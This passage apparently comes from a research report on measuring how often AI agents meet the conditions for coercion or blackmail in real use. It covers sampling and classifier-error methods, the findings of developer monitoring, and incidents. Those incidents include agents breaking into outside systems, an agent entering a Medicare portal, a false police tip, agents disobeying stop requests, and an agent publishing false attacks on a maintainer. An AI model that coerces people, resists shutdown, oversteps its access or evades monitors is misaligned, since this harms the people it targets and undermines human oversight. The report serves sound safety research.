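Pinterest has a similar measurement problem, since it wants to know what share of views go to content that breaks its rules, and such content is rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has estimated this share every day for over a year. A study of agents could adapt it as follows:

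1. Define the population, such as every episode that an agent product ran in one month, with a fixed rule for dividing the work of agents that never stop.
2. Sort the episodes by type of deployment and draw whole episodes at random within each type, with a higher chance of selection for mail and personnel agents. Every episode needs some chance of selection.
3. Have a model read each transcript and label every condition and stage separately, with a quotation to support each positive label.
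4. Have people check every episode that the model flags and a random sample of the others.
5. Weight each confirmed episode by the inverse of its chance of selection.
6. Report how often the conditions occur in the same episode, including the lack of human review, with an interval.

The last step matters because the conditions can coincide a hundred times more often in one case than in another, even when their separate shares are the same, as the chain of conditional probabilities showed.

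In an invented example, a developer's agents run 100 million episodes a year, of which 1 million involve mail or personnel work. Researchers sample 50,000 episodes from that group and 50,000 from the rest, and find 20 exposed episodes in the first sample and none in the second. The raw rate is 200 per million. Weighting each sample by its group's share of all episodes lowers the estimate to 4 per million, or about 400 exposed episodes a year.

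The example also shows a drawback of oversampling. The 20 cases give a 95% interval of roughly 240 to 620 exposed episodes for mail and personnel agents. The other sample contained none, but that is still compatible with almost 6,000 exposed episodes among the remaining 99 million. Most of the uncertainty about the total therefore comes from the group that the researchers considered safe. If they want to estimate the total and not just the number for office agents, they should keep a large sample of coding and customer-service episodes.

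Pinterest also uses scores from its existing safety models to choose which items to sample. This raised the share of violating items in its samples by 6 to 11 times without using the scores as labels. A similar score for agents might depend on which folders an agent opened. In a simulation, weighting the sample by the score made the interval about 46% narrower, but weighting by the fourth power of the score made it 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself. With such extreme weights, a single sampled violating item that had almost no chance of selection can dominate the estimate.

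Episodes from the same deployment also resemble one another, so twenty exposed episodes from one director's mailbox are much weaker evidence about other firms than twenty from different companies. The researchers could account for this in the interval by repeatedly resampling whole deployments, much as Biyani and colleagues resampled whole tasks.

### Who holds the data

No single party has all the data the study needs. The developer can see what text enters the model's context, but Anthropic, for example, cannot reliably group its business customers' requests into episodes. The deploying company can see its own mail, permissions and chain of command, but it may run too few agents to observe a rare combination of preconditions. A tool vendor, such as the company that hosts the mailbox, can see which messages an agent opened and what it sent, but not the agent's reasoning.

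Privacy-preserving analysis would let these parties share counts without revealing the mail itself. A model reads the transcripts inside the systems that already hold them, and researchers receive only totals or descriptions of large groups. Anthropic analyzed agent use this way, and privacy constraints prevented its researchers from manually inspecting the underlying data. It also excluded groups of similar actions that came from too few calls or customers. This protects individual customers, but it could also remove the cases this study is looking for, such as a group of ten exposed episodes at three firms. Adding the counts from all participating companies before applying a minimum would reduce that risk.

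Human checking is harder to reconcile with privacy. Staff at the deploying company who already have authority to read the mail could check the flagged episodes and report only yes or no for each. This would create a list of the company's most damaging messages, so the staff would need to delete the supporting quotations quickly. Dobi and colleagues use their labels only for measurement and never to act against users. A similar promise might persuade more companies to take part.

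### Classifier errors when cases are rare

Suppose all the conditions are present in 10 of 1 million episodes. A classifier flags 90% of those 10 (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9% of the rest (its specificity). It would flag about 9 true cases and 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Reporting the raw share of flagged episodes would overstate exposure by about 100 times.

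The usual remedy is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two sources of positive results:

**observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)**

Solving for the true rate gives:

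**true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Here the observed rate is 1,009 in a million. The correction gives (0.001009 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or about 10 in a million, which is right. But it works only because the example assumes that the researchers know the specificity exactly. With the same 1,009 flags, a tiny error in the specificity changes the answer completely:

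| Specificity that researchers assume | Corrected number of cases in 1 million |
|---|---|
| 99.89% | −101 |
| 99.90% | 10 |
| 99.91% | 121 |

Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that the correction often gives negative estimates, even though the number of exposed episodes cannot be negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as happens when a classifier is little better than chance. In this example the denominator is 0.899, which is large enough to avoid that problem, but the numerator is unreliable. The researchers subtract an expected 1,000 false alarms from 1,009 flags, and the remaining 9 may be noise.

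Checking more episodes by hand won't solve this. Estimating the specificity from 10,000 hand-checked ordinary episodes would by itself add a standard error of about 350 cases, and reducing that to 10 cases would require checking about 12 million episodes. Even if the specificity were known exactly, chance variation in the number of false alarms would leave a standard error of about 35 cases.

The correction works much better for common conditions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applied it to a survey of security flaws in add-on skills for agents. Although the classifier's specificity was only 94.2%, the correction only moved the observed rate from 26.1% to 26.5%. Edwards and colleagues give an example with a much lower rate, in which 5.3% of a group of pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The error was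 that large partly because the researchers had estimated the specificity from only 32 people without HIV.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval to the correction and a way to choose hand-labeled examples that narrows it. For a condition this rare, nearly all of those examples should be ordinary episodes, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. Edwards and colleagues add that the error rates must carry over to the population under study. A classifier that rarely raises false alarms on code might raise many on office mail, where people often discuss replacing software.

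#### A second review stage

The study design above avoids most of this difficulty because people read every flagged episode. In the example, they would read 1,009 transcripts, confirm 9, and divide that 9 by the sensitivity of 0.9 to estimate 10 cases. If they make no mistakes and know the sensitivity, the 95% interval is about 5 to 19 cases. The correction alone would give an interval from below zero to about 80, even with the specificity known exactly.

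Tang and colleagues used the same model for both stages. Its first pass through the coding sessions produced 29,896 apparent breakdowns, and its second pass kept only 53.9% of them. The first pass often flagged behavior that was a breakdown by the model's own standards, although the developer had not complained. This error is a particular danger with goal conflicts, where a labeler may find a conflict that nobody at the company would recognize. Two experts then judged 200 of the remaining records and accepted 93%, which is good enough for studying common breakdowns. For exposed episodes, a second stage that wrongly kept 1% of the 1,000 false alarms would add ten false cases to the nine real ones, so two people should independently check whatever it keeps.

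Oversampling helps here too. Suppose 8 of the 10 true cases are among 20,000 episodes with mail agents. The classifier would flag about 7 true cases and 20 false ones in that group, so roughly a quarter of the flags would be correct.

A second stage cannot recover cases that the classifier never flagged. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model that judged the work of real transaction agents and found that it caught only about 20% of the kinds of defect present. In one part of the study the judge flagged nothing, and no correction can recover a true rate from zero flags. If the exposure classifier caught only 20% of true cases, reviewers would confirm about 2 of the 10, and dividing by an assumed sensitivity of 0.9 would leave the estimate at about 2.

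Random checks are very unlikely to find the missed cases. With a sensitivity of 90%, one true case remains among 999,000 unflagged episodes, and a random check of 10,000 has a 1% chance of including it. Researchers could better estimate sensitivity by planting shutdown notices and damaging messages in copies of real transcripts, as Biyani and colleagues did with their stop requests, and counting how many the classifier catches. Planted notices are probably more explicit than real ones, so this test would tend to overstate the sensitivity. Planting gossip, hints and half-finished plans as well would make it more useful.

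### Tests built from real use

Counting the conditions would measure how often agents encounter them, but not how agents behave when they do. Tests that start from recorded use can help connect exposure to behavior. The replay method of Williams and colleagues, described earlier, regenerates the last response in real conversations with a new model.

The clearest advantage of replaying conversations is realism. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and about 99% to 100% of traditional evaluations. Replaying conversations also produced useful forecasts. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For types of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half between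 models, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

Overall, replay did no better than assuming that each type of misbehavior would stay as common as it was with the previous model. It had the lower error in only 11 of 20 categories. It did better mainly where behavior changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real product, so better engineering should reduce them.

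The main limitation for coercion is that the ChatGPT analysis excluded enterprise and API traffic, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so it probably missed most settings in which an agent reads a company's mail. OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In the classifier example, exposure alone occurs in one episode in 100,000, which is below that limit if each episode contains more than two messages.

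Outside researchers have even less data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, to forecast rates of misbehavior in real use. The average forecast was within roughly a factor of three of the real rate, but errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehavior most relevant to agents. *SWE-chat* (2026) is closer to agent use because it contains whole coding-agent sessions, with 2 million tool calls as of September 2026. It could support a first count of shutdown notices and goal conflicts, but it probably contains few personnel files or private letters because its contributors are volunteers who work on public code.

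Biyani and colleagues' method adds a rare condition to an otherwise real session. They replayed sessions from SWE-chat, and other models judged the resulting tests much harder to recognize as evaluations than tests built from benchmark tasks. Across these sessions, the models disobeyed 1.4% of the stop requests. Qwen 3.8 27B disobeyed 6.1%, while four of the seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, always complied. Disobeying meant postponing the shutdown, refusing it or carrying on with the task, none of which is coercion. The researchers planted no secret for the agents to use against anyone.

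Those rates come from a setup where the agent could confirm that a request was genuine by checking a digital signature. Without that option, Fable 5's disobedience rate on a set of benchmark tasks rose from 0% to 23%. Most of the additional disobedience across the models consisted of silently continuing to work. An IT manager's note about switching assistants has no such signature, so the figures without verification may be closer to what a mail agent would do.

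Researchers could extend the approach to coercion by taking recorded mail sessions in which the agent had already read something damaging about a decision-maker, inserting a notice that the agent will be replaced, and replaying the sessions with simulated tools. This would measure how often the agent turns to coercion when the preconditions are met, using realistic mail and secrets. The counting study would show how much weight to give each kind of session. It would also supply real replacement notices to copy, since the model may again easily recognize a test that uses invented ones.

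## What developers' monitoring of their agents has found

Developers already examine their agents' records on a large scale, but they search for misbehavior rather than the conditions that might lead to it. If they confirmed that an agent had coerced someone, an estimator could count that event, whatever the circumstances. When a developer finds some other harmful act months after it happened, the delay is evidence about detection probability, or how likely a coercive act is to come to light. None of the incidents below was blackmail, so they are evidence only about detection probability.

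### OpenAI's staff coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitors the coding agents its own staff use. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time, reads the full record of a run, including what the agent saw, the tools it used and the reasoning it wrote. It raises an alert if it finds signs of misalignment, meaning that the agent acted against the wishes of the people in charge of it. Each alert has a severity level that affects how soon a person looks at it, and staff receive the more serious alerts within 30 minutes.

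The system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and processed tens of millions of runs in about five months. About 1,000 runs produced moderate-level alerts, many of them because staff were testing the agents or the monitor. No run produced an alert at the highest level. If "tens of millions" means between 10 and 100 million, between one run in 100,000 and one in 10,000 produced a moderate alert. The rate excluding tests was lower.

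Much of what the monitor found was overeager agents working around restrictions to finish a user's task. OpenAI reported no sabotage or scheming, and no evidence that an agent was trying to preserve itself. One case resembled a threat. After something had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, the agent began to answer with dangerous commands and a claim that an angry user was threatening to fire whoever was reading. OpenAI considered this closer to extreme confusion than to a serious attempt at manipulation, though the agent may also have been trying to stop the messages. A classifier that searched for threatening language would probably flag this run, and a person would then have to decide whether the agent meant to coerce anyone.

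OpenAI also compared the monitor with its employees and found that it had flagged every case they reported. This is a useful minimum check, but a monitor could pass it and still miss many cases. Suppose agents misbehave in 100 runs, blatantly in 50 and subtly in the other 50. Employees report 20 of the blatant cases and none of the subtle ones, while the monitor catches all the blatant cases and 10 of the subtle ones. The monitor has flagged 100% of the cases employees reported but only 60% of all cases. The comparison would measure the monitor's sensitivity only if employees were as likely to notice the cases it misses as the cases it catches.

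A monitor built on the same kind of model as the agent may also share the agent's blind spots. An OpenAI researcher acknowledged this concern and said the company runs several monitors, including older models, over each record. This should reduce the risk but not remove it, because models from one developer share much of their training.

Even a perfect monitor of these agents would provide little information about agents in mail or personnel work. A coding agent mostly reads source code, error messages and technical documents. It has little reason to open a manager's private letters, so the first term in the exposure chain, leverage, is probably close to zero. The absence of the most serious alerts may therefore reflect a lack of opportunity. The other terms may differ too. Staff at an AI developer presumably often write about retiring and replacing models, so their agents may read more replacement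 notices than agents in an ordinary office. The number of exposed runs determines how low a rate of coercion the absence of alerts can rule out, but OpenAI's figures count only what agents did, not what they had read.

### Anthropic's searches of its transcripts

Anthropic's largest searches had a narrower purpose. On July 23, 2026, the company began checking whether its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, across six of 141,006 test runs, Claude gained access to the systems of three real organizations. The models had been instructed to break into a fictional target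 and wrongly told that they had no internet access.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the count was incomplete. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic reported that it had used an AI agent to search quickly and had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling records for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The original search apparently never included these transcripts, so reading the included ones more accurately would not have revealed the incident.

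Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all the records of its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, many evaluations outside cybersecurity, reinforcement learning environments, in which models train by trial and error, and logs of subagents (agents started by another agent). A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

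The search covered 481 million transcripts. The sources Anthropic names are testing, training and internal records, though its list ends with "and more". The total is therefore not a count of customers' sessions and can't be used as the number of episodes in the firm's calculation.

The search was also for internet access, not coercion. A threat sent through a company's own mail system needs no web address, so the first pass could have left the transcript among the roughly 472 million that Claude never reviewed. If the collection included runs of the blackmail test, a model could have threatened Kyle Johnson in one of them without changing the published result.

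#### A second reading of the same incidents

Anthropic changed its interpretation of the incidents it had already found after examining them more closely. In July, it considered them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models had written that their targets were part of a simulation. For the September assessment, researchers reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, questioned the models and examined their internal activity. They concluded that the models had interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

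Anyone counting cases of coercion would face the same problem. For the letters to the finance director's wife, the agent's written reasoning may be the main evidence of purpose. An automated scan of millions of records can't examine each one as closely as these few transcripts were examined, so it will misclassify some of the acts it finds.

Anthropic also tested its monitoring on these incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught these behaviors. The classifiers behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Another set of monitors, which read the models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the most serious incident because they also classified the environment as simulated.

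These tests are some of the only public evidence on how well monitors catch serious acts that happened outside a planned exercise, but they involve very few cases. If a monitor catches two of three incidents, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 9% to 99%. Anthropic also developed some of these monitors after it knew about the incidents, so catching those incidents is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch the next one.

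### How long discovery took

In several cases, both the date of the act and the date on which the developer found it are public:

| What happened | Date of the act | Developer found it | Delay | Affected party learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test | January 2026 | August 2026 | About seven months | By September 9 |
| Three Claude models entered three organizations' systems during tests | April 2026 for the earliest | July 24 | About three months for the earliest | From July 27 |
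| OpenAI agent accessed a Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | By August 12 | Up to 55 days | September 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days | October 7 |

#### The false police tip

The tip came from an automated process in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the page's form, claiming to remember someone who matched a description. The Indian Express reports that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms.

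The police gave the dates and called the delay unacceptable in a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that the police had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them. Their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

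A false tip could hurt a real person, but this one made no demand and did not aim to change a decision about the model or its task. It is relevant here because, like a threatening email, it was a short, ordinary message sent through a channel the agent could already use, so an alarm for break-ins would not catch it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the October report that disclosed this type of case, describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behavior as much less severe than the earlier break-ins. This may explain why Anthropic announced on September 9 that its search had found no further incidents of similar severity, and then found the tip less than three weeks later. The tip may have been in the records it searched but below the severity threshold, or in records it didn't search. In either case, the announcement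 covered only incidents of a particular kind above a particular severity.

#### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases its timeline on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. An internal OpenAI agent without the public models' safeguards was assigned to research medical spending. Early on June 19 in Australia (June 18 in the United States), it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public data.

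OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed the responsible agency on September 10, at an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff saw the message the next day. The agency had not noticed the access on its own. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

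Some details remain disputed. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company later publicly listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. The same article cites an analysis by the news site The Record, which suggested that the portal's code had offered guest access and that the agent may have done what the site allowed. The agent's logs are not public, so outsiders can't settle these details. For an estimator, this means that even a discovered act may stay uncertain in a database for months.

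In March, three months before the portal incident, OpenAI had reported 99.9% coverage of its internal coding traffic. That is consistent with the later review, which covered evaluation and training runs that were apparently not part of that traffic. Which records a coverage figure includes can matter much more than the percentage. A reader who remembered only "99.9%" would have expected OpenAI to find the incident within hours.

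Anthropic believes the behavior in its cybersecurity incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That seems reasonable for the break-ins it describes. But neither the Medicare agent nor the model that sent the police tip had instructions to attack anyone, so ordinary assignments can also lead to harmful acts that go unnoticed for weeks.

#### What the delays do to a count

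At least two of the discoveries depended on an earlier incident. Anthropic searched its cybersecurity tests because of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. OpenAI's wider review also followed that incident, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Without it, both companies might have taken much longer to look. Misbehavior therefore became much more likely to be detected in the summer of 2026, and a chart of disclosures by month would seem to show a surge of misbehavior from July to October, even though some of the acts happened months earlier.

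Delays also make the most recent period look safer than it was. If agents commit one harmful act a month and the developer always takes three months to find it, a count at the end of December would include only nine of the year's twelve acts, and none after September. Epidemiologists correct recent disease counts for this kind of lag, using the usual delay between infection and report. The table's four entries are far too few to estimate a usual delay for AI agents. They also leave out acts that nobody has found, so the true delays are probably longer.

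After the October disclosures, Trump administration officials said that AI companies must notify affected parties of incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Such a rule could have shortened the roughly four weeks between OpenAI's internal record and its email to Australia, or the nine days that Philadelphia waited, but it would not by itself have led either developer to find the incident sooner.

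### Records outside the monitoring

A different failure affected Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run there from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article about the company's August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic.

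The company still had the raw transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed everything the people had written and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations across their whole sample could have been put to both harmless and harmful use.

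This gap concerned what people asked a model for, not what agents did, but it matters for counting coercion because an empty log looks the same whether nothing happened or the logging was off. For eleven months, anyone who relied on the log would have seen no flagged traffic from these platforms. Anthropic had not considered the platforms as a source of risk in its previous risk report, published in February while the gap was still open. The company concluded that similar problems it did not know about were now more likely.

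These failures occurred at different points, and detection probability can be split accordingly:

**detection probability = P(covered) × P(flagged | covered) × P(recognized | flagged)**

An act is covered if a record of it exists and someone searches that record. The human-feedback gap and the batch that Anthropic missed both reduced coverage, the first term. The monitors that missed one of the three main incidents show a weakness in the second term, the chance that monitoring flags a covered act. The third term is the chance that a reviewer correctly interprets a flagged act. The interpretation of Anthropic's incidents changed, which shows that a correct reading is not guaranteed.

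Suppose the three terms have the invented values 90%, 60% and 90%. The detection probability is then about 49%, so a developer would record about 1.2 of the 2.5 coercive acts expected in the earlier example. Raising coverage from 90% to 99.9% would increase the detection probability only to 54%, because the monitor would still miss 40% of the acts in the records it read.

Developers also do not publish everything they find. OpenAI told one Australian agency about activity on its site only on September 24, two weeks after its first notices to other agencies. The company explained that this activity had not met its disclosure thresholds but did not define those thresholds in its post, Bot Mutiny reports. Anthropic withheld one incident completely from its August risk report. The company had Claude review a draft of the report, and Claude wrote that the incident was among the most informative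 about the model's alignment and that Anthropic could have published a less specific version, according to The Next Web.

Developers also have not published the total number of incidents behind the cases they describe. In a September letter, the office of U.S. Representative Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not answered a question about how many times in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorized containers, the restricted environments they are supposed to stay in. An answer would have given outsiders a first idea of how many unauthorized acts a developer knows about for each one it describes publicly, though not how many involved coercion.

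## What public incident reports show

People outside the AI companies can't search agents' transcripts, so they depend on what users, victims and journalists publish. The best-documented public case that resembles coercion dates from February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent, and the agent published an attack on his character.

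### The matplotlib case

The agent went by the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Matplotlib's maintainers accept new code only if a human who understands the change is involved, and they had set this task aside for beginners, so closing the agent's request was routine.

Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then went through his past contributions, searched the web for personal information about him, and wrote about 1,100 words claiming that he had rejected the code out of insecurity and prejudice. Some of the details were false. The agent published the text on its own blog and linked to it in the discussion of the code change. Willison (2026) quotes the comment, in which the agent addressed Shambaugh by username and told him to "judge the code, not the coder".

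The pressure didn't work. Shambaugh wrote about the attack publicly, and the agent later apologized. The maintainers also decided they would not have accepted the change from anyone, because the speed gain was too fragile. But about a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent, mostly where people had followed a link to the agent's blog rather than to his account or the full discussion.

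#### What the owner disclosed

The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. Shambaugh published the main points of the owner's account. The owner had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, manage its own schedule, and blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it. After the agent reported the negative reactions, the owner told it only to "act more professional".

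The statement includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The owner probably left out "not", since the sentence stands between two denials, but the error matters because this is the only testimony from the person who ran the agent. The owner also switched between models from several companies, so the case is not evidence about any particular model's propensity.

The agent's personality came from a text file that it could edit. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, not to be an asshole, and not to leak private information. The owner did not know when the line about not backing down was added. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since it contained none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. A few sentences encouraging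 initiative could also change behavior a great deal in the stress tests.

It is uncertain whether the agent acted on its own. It was publicly active day and night for 59 hours, and Shambaugh found that the attack came eight hours in. A person is therefore unlikely to have typed everything, but the owner could have sent a single instruction at any point. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or prompted it in a chat. These are only his estimates, and he was the target of the attack. If the owner did order it, the case is an example of a person using AI to harass or extort others, and it should not be counted among agents that coerce on their own initiative.

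### Coercion or retaliation

Lynch and colleagues write that the agent published the piece to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. The circumstances allow this interpretation. Maintainers can reopen a closed request, so Shambaugh could still reverse the decision when the post appeared. The agent also sent him the link and told him how to decide.

The main reason to call it retaliation is that the agent never offered to remove the post, or to hold anything back, if Shambaugh accepted the code. The attack was already public by the time he saw the link, so giving in would not have spared him. In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned, including "Fight back" and the observation that blog posts create a permanent record of bad behavior. This sounds more like punishment or self-defense than bargaining. The owner had also told the agent to blog about its work and its dealings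 with other programmers, so a post about a rejection was part of its normal output and is weak evidence of a plan to apply pressure.

The missing condition rules out blackmail but not coercion. An act can be coercive without a demand, as in the earlier example of telling the finance director's wife about his affair to stop the switch. Whether this post was an attempt at coercion depends on whether MJ Rathbun meant it to change the decision. The comment addressed to Shambaugh suggests the agent did, at least in part. An angry post that asks a maintainer to reconsider can be ordinary criticism, but this one also made false claims about a named person's motives, which could damage him regardless of the code's quality. An attempt at coercion therefore seems somewhat more likely than pure retaliation, though the agent's output contains signs of both.

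The agent's reasoning from those hours might help, but outsiders have only its public actions and the files that it and its owner later posted. Until someone publishes the full logs, an estimator could give the case a fractional weight. Multiplying Shambaugh's 75% probability that the agent was autonomous by an invented 60% probability that its purpose was coercive gives 0.45 of a coercive event, though the case would count as zero in a tally of blackmail.

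### How the case fits the preconditions

If the owner's account is true, the case clearly meets only one of the four preconditions, the lack of human review. The agent faced no threat of replacement. The maintainers refused one contribution, and the agent went on offering code to other projects.

A goal conflict, as defined earlier, has to involve the people in charge of the agent. Shambaugh was not one of them, and the agent's owner still wanted it to contribute code. A labeler following that definition would record no conflict, even though Shambaugh had blocked what the agent was trying to do.

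Leverage is just as hard to classify. The agent combined Shambaugh's public record with false claims and published the result on a blog it controlled, without having found any secret. Shambaugh points out that people might pay to avoid a fake accusation too, so having done nothing wrong doesn't protect them. If the means to publish damaging claims counts as leverage, then any agent that can search the web and post to it has some leverage over everyone whose name it knows. MJ Rathbun also did its research after the rejection, which makes this a real example of an agent creating part of its own exposure.

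A count of exposure that used the office definitions would therefore have missed this episode. Widening the definitions to include it would make exposure common and the propensity per exposed episode very small, because maintainers presumably reject agents' code very often and Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind. Combining such a small propensity with rates from the blackmail tests would be a mistake, so "an outsider blocks the agent's task" is better treated as a separate kind of situation in the sum, with its own frequency and propensity.

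### An unverified story about an employee's mail

On a TechCrunch podcast in January 2026, Barmak Meftah, a partner at the venture capital firm Ballistic Ventures, told a story much closer to the blackmail tests. According to Inc. Russia's retelling, he described an employee who tried to stop a company's AI agent from doing something. The agent searched the employee's mailbox, found compromising messages, and threatened to send them to the board of directors. Meftah added that, from the agent's point of view, it was protecting the user and the company.

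If the story is accurate, the agent's behavior was blackmail under any of the definitions discussed earlier. The agent would have searched for leverage because someone stood in its way, and the stress tests don't include that kind of search. The incident would also show that a goal conflict can be enough to lead to blackmail in a real office, without any threat to shut the agent down.

| | Matplotlib case | Meftah's story |
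|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Public record, false claims and a blog | Compromising messages in the employee's mailbox |
| Replacement threat | None | None mentioned |
| Goal conflict | With an outsider, not with the owner | With an employee who tried to restrict the agent |
| Human review | None before publication, according to the owner | Not stated |
| Conditional threat | No | Yes |
| Public evidence | Posts, comments and activity records | None |

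But the retelling doesn't identify the company, employee or model, and it includes no messages, logs or date. It also doesn't explain how Meftah learned of the incident, or whether the agent was doing real work or taking part in a trial. Stories like this can change as people repeat them, and a red-team exercise could easily become "a case at a company". Meftah also has a commercial interest, because his firm has invested in Witness AI, which sells software for monitoring how companies use AI and had raised $58 million that week. The story may still be true, but an estimator can't count it as a confirmed event and can at most use it as a reason to ask companies about similar cases.

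### Collecting cases from social media

Individual stories can't show whether such behavior is becoming more common. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to collect cases systematically from X (formerly Twitter), where users often share screenshots of AI systems behaving badly. They looked for scheming and related behavior that was only misaligned or only covert. Coercion is not one of their categories, although an agent that threatened its user would normally count as misaligned.

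The researchers' search covered posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. Each post had to include a term for AI, a word suggesting either scheming or alarm, and an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model then removed clearly irrelevant posts, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the rest from 0 to 9.

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
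| Posts that passed the first screen | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Distinct incidents, after merging duplicates | 698 |

The score combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behavior. A 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that clearly shows misaligned or covert behavior, and an ordinary mistake must be the less likely explanation, but the evidence may be partial or the behavior minor. A 7 should concern a skeptical expert, and a 9 requires unambiguous evidence of a serious act that was both strategic and covert. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one (the matplotlib case) scored 8 and none scored 9. Almost three quarters of the incidents therefore received the lowest qualifying score.

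Merging duplicates mattered because a few stories spread widely. One incident, in which an agent deleted a user's email, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. The researchers grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that mentioned the same product and the same type of action within 60 days. They hand-checked only groups of three or more posts. In one of these, the software had merged six separate cases of Claude deleting data, so among the smaller groups there are probably still some separate incidents merged by mistake and some duplicates left unmerged.

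#### The check on 52 posts

To test the scoring, two experts scored 52 posts with the same rubric. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalizes large differences more than small ones. Kappa was 0.70 between the experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus, the highest among nine models.

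This agreement is respectable, but it doesn't show that the model judges posts better than a person does. The consensus was usually the average of two people's scores, which is a steadier basis for comparison than one person's score. The researchers also used the same 52 posts to choose the model and to report its agreement, which tends to overstate the chosen model's agreement.

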